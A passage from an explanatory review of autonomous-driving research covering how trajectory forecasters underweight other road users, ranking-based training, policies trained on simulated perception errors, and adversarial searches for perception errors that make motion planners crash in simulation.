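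Forecasting networks seem to underestimate the influence of others even without robust training. Rahimi and colleagues simulated each scene with and without one neighbour, then compared the actual change in the pedestrian's path with the change that each of six networks predicted. The average error was between 0.02 and 0.05 when the neighbour had no influence, and between 0.33 and 0.72 when it had a direct influence. AutoBots, the network they examined most closely, systematically predicted too small a change.

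A network that ignored all other road users would score almost perfectly on neighbours without influence, so the low errors there don't show that the networks can reason about traffic. Such a network would also pass the test by Roelofs and colleagues that removes only irrelevant road users. Rewarding stable forecasts is safe only if a second test checks that the forecasts change when they should.

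Newer methods still focus on irrelevant road users. *Super Agents and Confounders* (2026) describes CRiTIC, a network that suppresses information from road users it classifies as having no influence. Another method, CaDeT, replaces features it classifies as irrelevant and trains the forecast to stay the same. Both reportedly improve robustness, which is useful if the network has identified the irrelevant road users correctly. If it misclassifies a driver who is about to yield as irrelevant, the training could remove information the car needs.

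### Traffic that responds

A recording contains only what happened, so it may show a driver slowing down to let a car in, but it cannot show what the driver would have done if the car had waited. Turlej (2023), in *Real-Time Generation of Safe Trajectories for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, notes that recorded data can show how sensor errors affect a car's choices, but not how those choices affect other drivers.

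Simulation can provide both versions. Rahimi and colleagues used their paired scenes to compare two ways of training AutoBots. The first removed neighbours without influence and kept the old path as the label. The second, called ranking, required the network's internal summary of the scene to change more when a more influential neighbour disappeared:

L = max(0, dᵢ − dⱼ + m)

Here neighbour j has more influence than neighbour i, d is how much the summary changes when a neighbour is removed, and m is a small margin. If m is 0.1 and removing i changes the summary by 0.3 but removing j changes it by only 0.2, the loss is 0.2. It reaches zero once the change for j exceeds that for i by at least 0.1. Training thus rewards the network for responding by different amounts to different people.

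In the simulator, the network estimated the influence of neighbours better with ranking than with the label-preserving method. Its forecasts were also generally better in denser crowds and in an unfamiliar layout. Rahimi and colleagues then trained the network jointly on the simulated pairs and real recordings of basketball players. The average forecast error on the recordings was 0.562 metres with ordinary training, 0.569 with the label-preserving method and 0.544 with ranking. The 3 per cent improvement is small, but it came from training on simulated pedestrians, who move very differently from basketball players. The study did not include drivers, who move differently from both groups.

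Testing in a simulator is not enough to measure reasoning about traffic if the task needs little interaction with other road users. Many tests only require a car to follow a road, and the real street on which fine-tuning helped so much with glare and rain had no intersections. Predicting that another driver will make room would not improve a model's score on such tests.

### Planning failures that begin in perception

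There are also good reasons to focus on perception, because a planner that handles traffic well can fail badly when it receives wrong information. Turlej used reinforcement learning to train three driving policies on simulated highways with merging lanes and exits. The first trained on the true positions and speeds of other vehicles, the second with random errors that changed at every step, and the third with errors that persisted, such as a vehicle that stayed undetected for some time. The table shows the percentage of 100 test drives that failed.

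| Training | True data | Changing errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| True data | 3% | 48% | 84% |
| Changing errors | 4% | 7% | 27% |
| Persistent errors | 3% | 2% | 3% |

The policy trained on true data could cope with the simulated traffic, so perception errors caused most of its failures in the other two tests. Either perfect perception or training on persistent errors would have prevented nearly all of those failures. Training on persistent errors also gave the lowest failure rate under changing errors. However, Turlej's results depend on simulated errors, and he had no suitable recordings from real sensors to test the policies on.

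Besides teaching the policy to ignore errors, the training changed how it drove. Reinforcement learning rewards the outcome of a drive, so the policy doesn't have to repeat the action it would have taken with perfect information. The retrained policy drove more cautiously, averaging 26.0 m/s on true data compared with 27.6 m/s for the policy trained without errors. It also accelerated and braked harder on average. In six further tests, each built around a particular perception error, it crashed less often than the other two policies. It still crashed in 31 per cent of cases when the speed of the vehicle ahead appeared 20 m/s too high, although some of these crashes may have been unavoidable.

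Better perception scores do not guarantee that a planner is safe. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) tested two conventional planners in simulation. They tuned the planners until neither crashed in 100 random samples of typical detector errors per scenario, then searched for more harmful errors. The search removed a vehicle from the planner's input just long enough to cause a collision, then restored as many detections as possible, with small errors in position and heading, without preventing the collision.

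In a left turn across traffic, one planner crashed when its input contained 389 correct detections and one missed detection. The average position error was 6 centimetres, and the input scored 0.98 out of 1 on the nuScenes detection measure. Most of the harmful inputs scored higher than 99 per cent of the results that BEVFusion, a strong detector, produced on real recordings. Simple lane following was harder to disrupt, and the highest-scoring input that caused a crash there scored 0.81.

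Perfect perception would have prevented these crashes, but no real detector is perfect, and raising a detector's average score further may not prevent them. The planner or the tracker needs to cope better with a brief error at a bad moment. Small random changes to the harmful inputs usually prevented the crash, which suggests that each failure depends on an unusual combination of errors. Sadeghi and colleagues could not estimate how often such combinations occur in practice and did not retrain the planners on them.

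Their tests also provide little evidence about traffic interaction. The other vehicles followed fixed, precomputed trajectories because letting them respond made very little difference in the chosen scenarios.

In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate the mistakes of three camera-based detectors, including false objects and errors that affect several vehicles together. They then used gradients to find realistic errors that made a learned planner collide in recorded city traffic. Their budget limited each hidden variable in the error model to within three standard deviations of its average.

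| Detector imitated | Collision rate with typical errors | Collision rate after the search |
|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.56% | 5.88% |
| BEVFormer | 3.36% | 6.20% |
| StreamPETR | 3.58% | 6.28% |

The errors that caused collisions were no larger overall than those of the real detector used for comparison. The planner had also trained on the output of whichever detector the network was imitating, so training on ordinary mistakes had not protected it against the worst plausible ones. Training on the errors found by the search might help, but Hanselmann and colleagues did not try this. Like many planning tests, theirs was open-loop, so other drivers could not react.

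Perception and planning can both contribute to the same crash. Repairing perception removes some failures, but others remain even when the car has detected the other vehicle. In tests by Seyam and colleagues, DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in nearly all its collisions.

### Could the same methods teach interaction?

The evidence suggests that the limit comes mainly from the choice of perturbation, label and test. Searching for difficult cases and training on them does not require the right answer to stay the same. The usual formula only needs a label that depends on the perturbed situation:

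min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y(x + δ)) ]

In the merging example, y(x + δ) is "merge" at 30 metres and "wait" at 20, so the search can include both gaps without teaching the wrong action. The set S could also include different responses by the driver behind. Labelling cases this way takes more work than copying the old label, because something has to determine the right action for every new case.

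Experiments on images suggest that a model can learn both to ignore harmless changes and to notice important ones. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes a network trained on both kinds of altered image, where people labelled the images whose meaning had changed. The network became relatively robust to both kinds when trained on them together, but training on one after the other worked less well. Tramèr and colleagues had less success when they added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training. This made classifiers better at noticing important changes, but those trained with large pixel budgets were still worse at it than an undefended classifier.

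The conflict between a fixed perturbation budget and a copied label does seem inherent, and neither more computing power nor a stronger attack can resolve it. If the budget is large enough to include a situation that requires a different action, the copied label is wrong for that situation. A smaller budget avoids this mistake but leaves out any example in which the correct action changes.

Even with correct labels, no model can know whether the driver behind will ease off or speed up when the two situations look identical at the start. A person might move slightly towards the lane, watch how the other driver responds, and then complete the merge or move back. To learn this, a planner needs simulated drivers who respond differently to the same movement, and a reward that counts both crashes and missed opportunities to merge. If the simulated drivers yield more readily than real ones, the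 planner may learn to pull out when it should wait.
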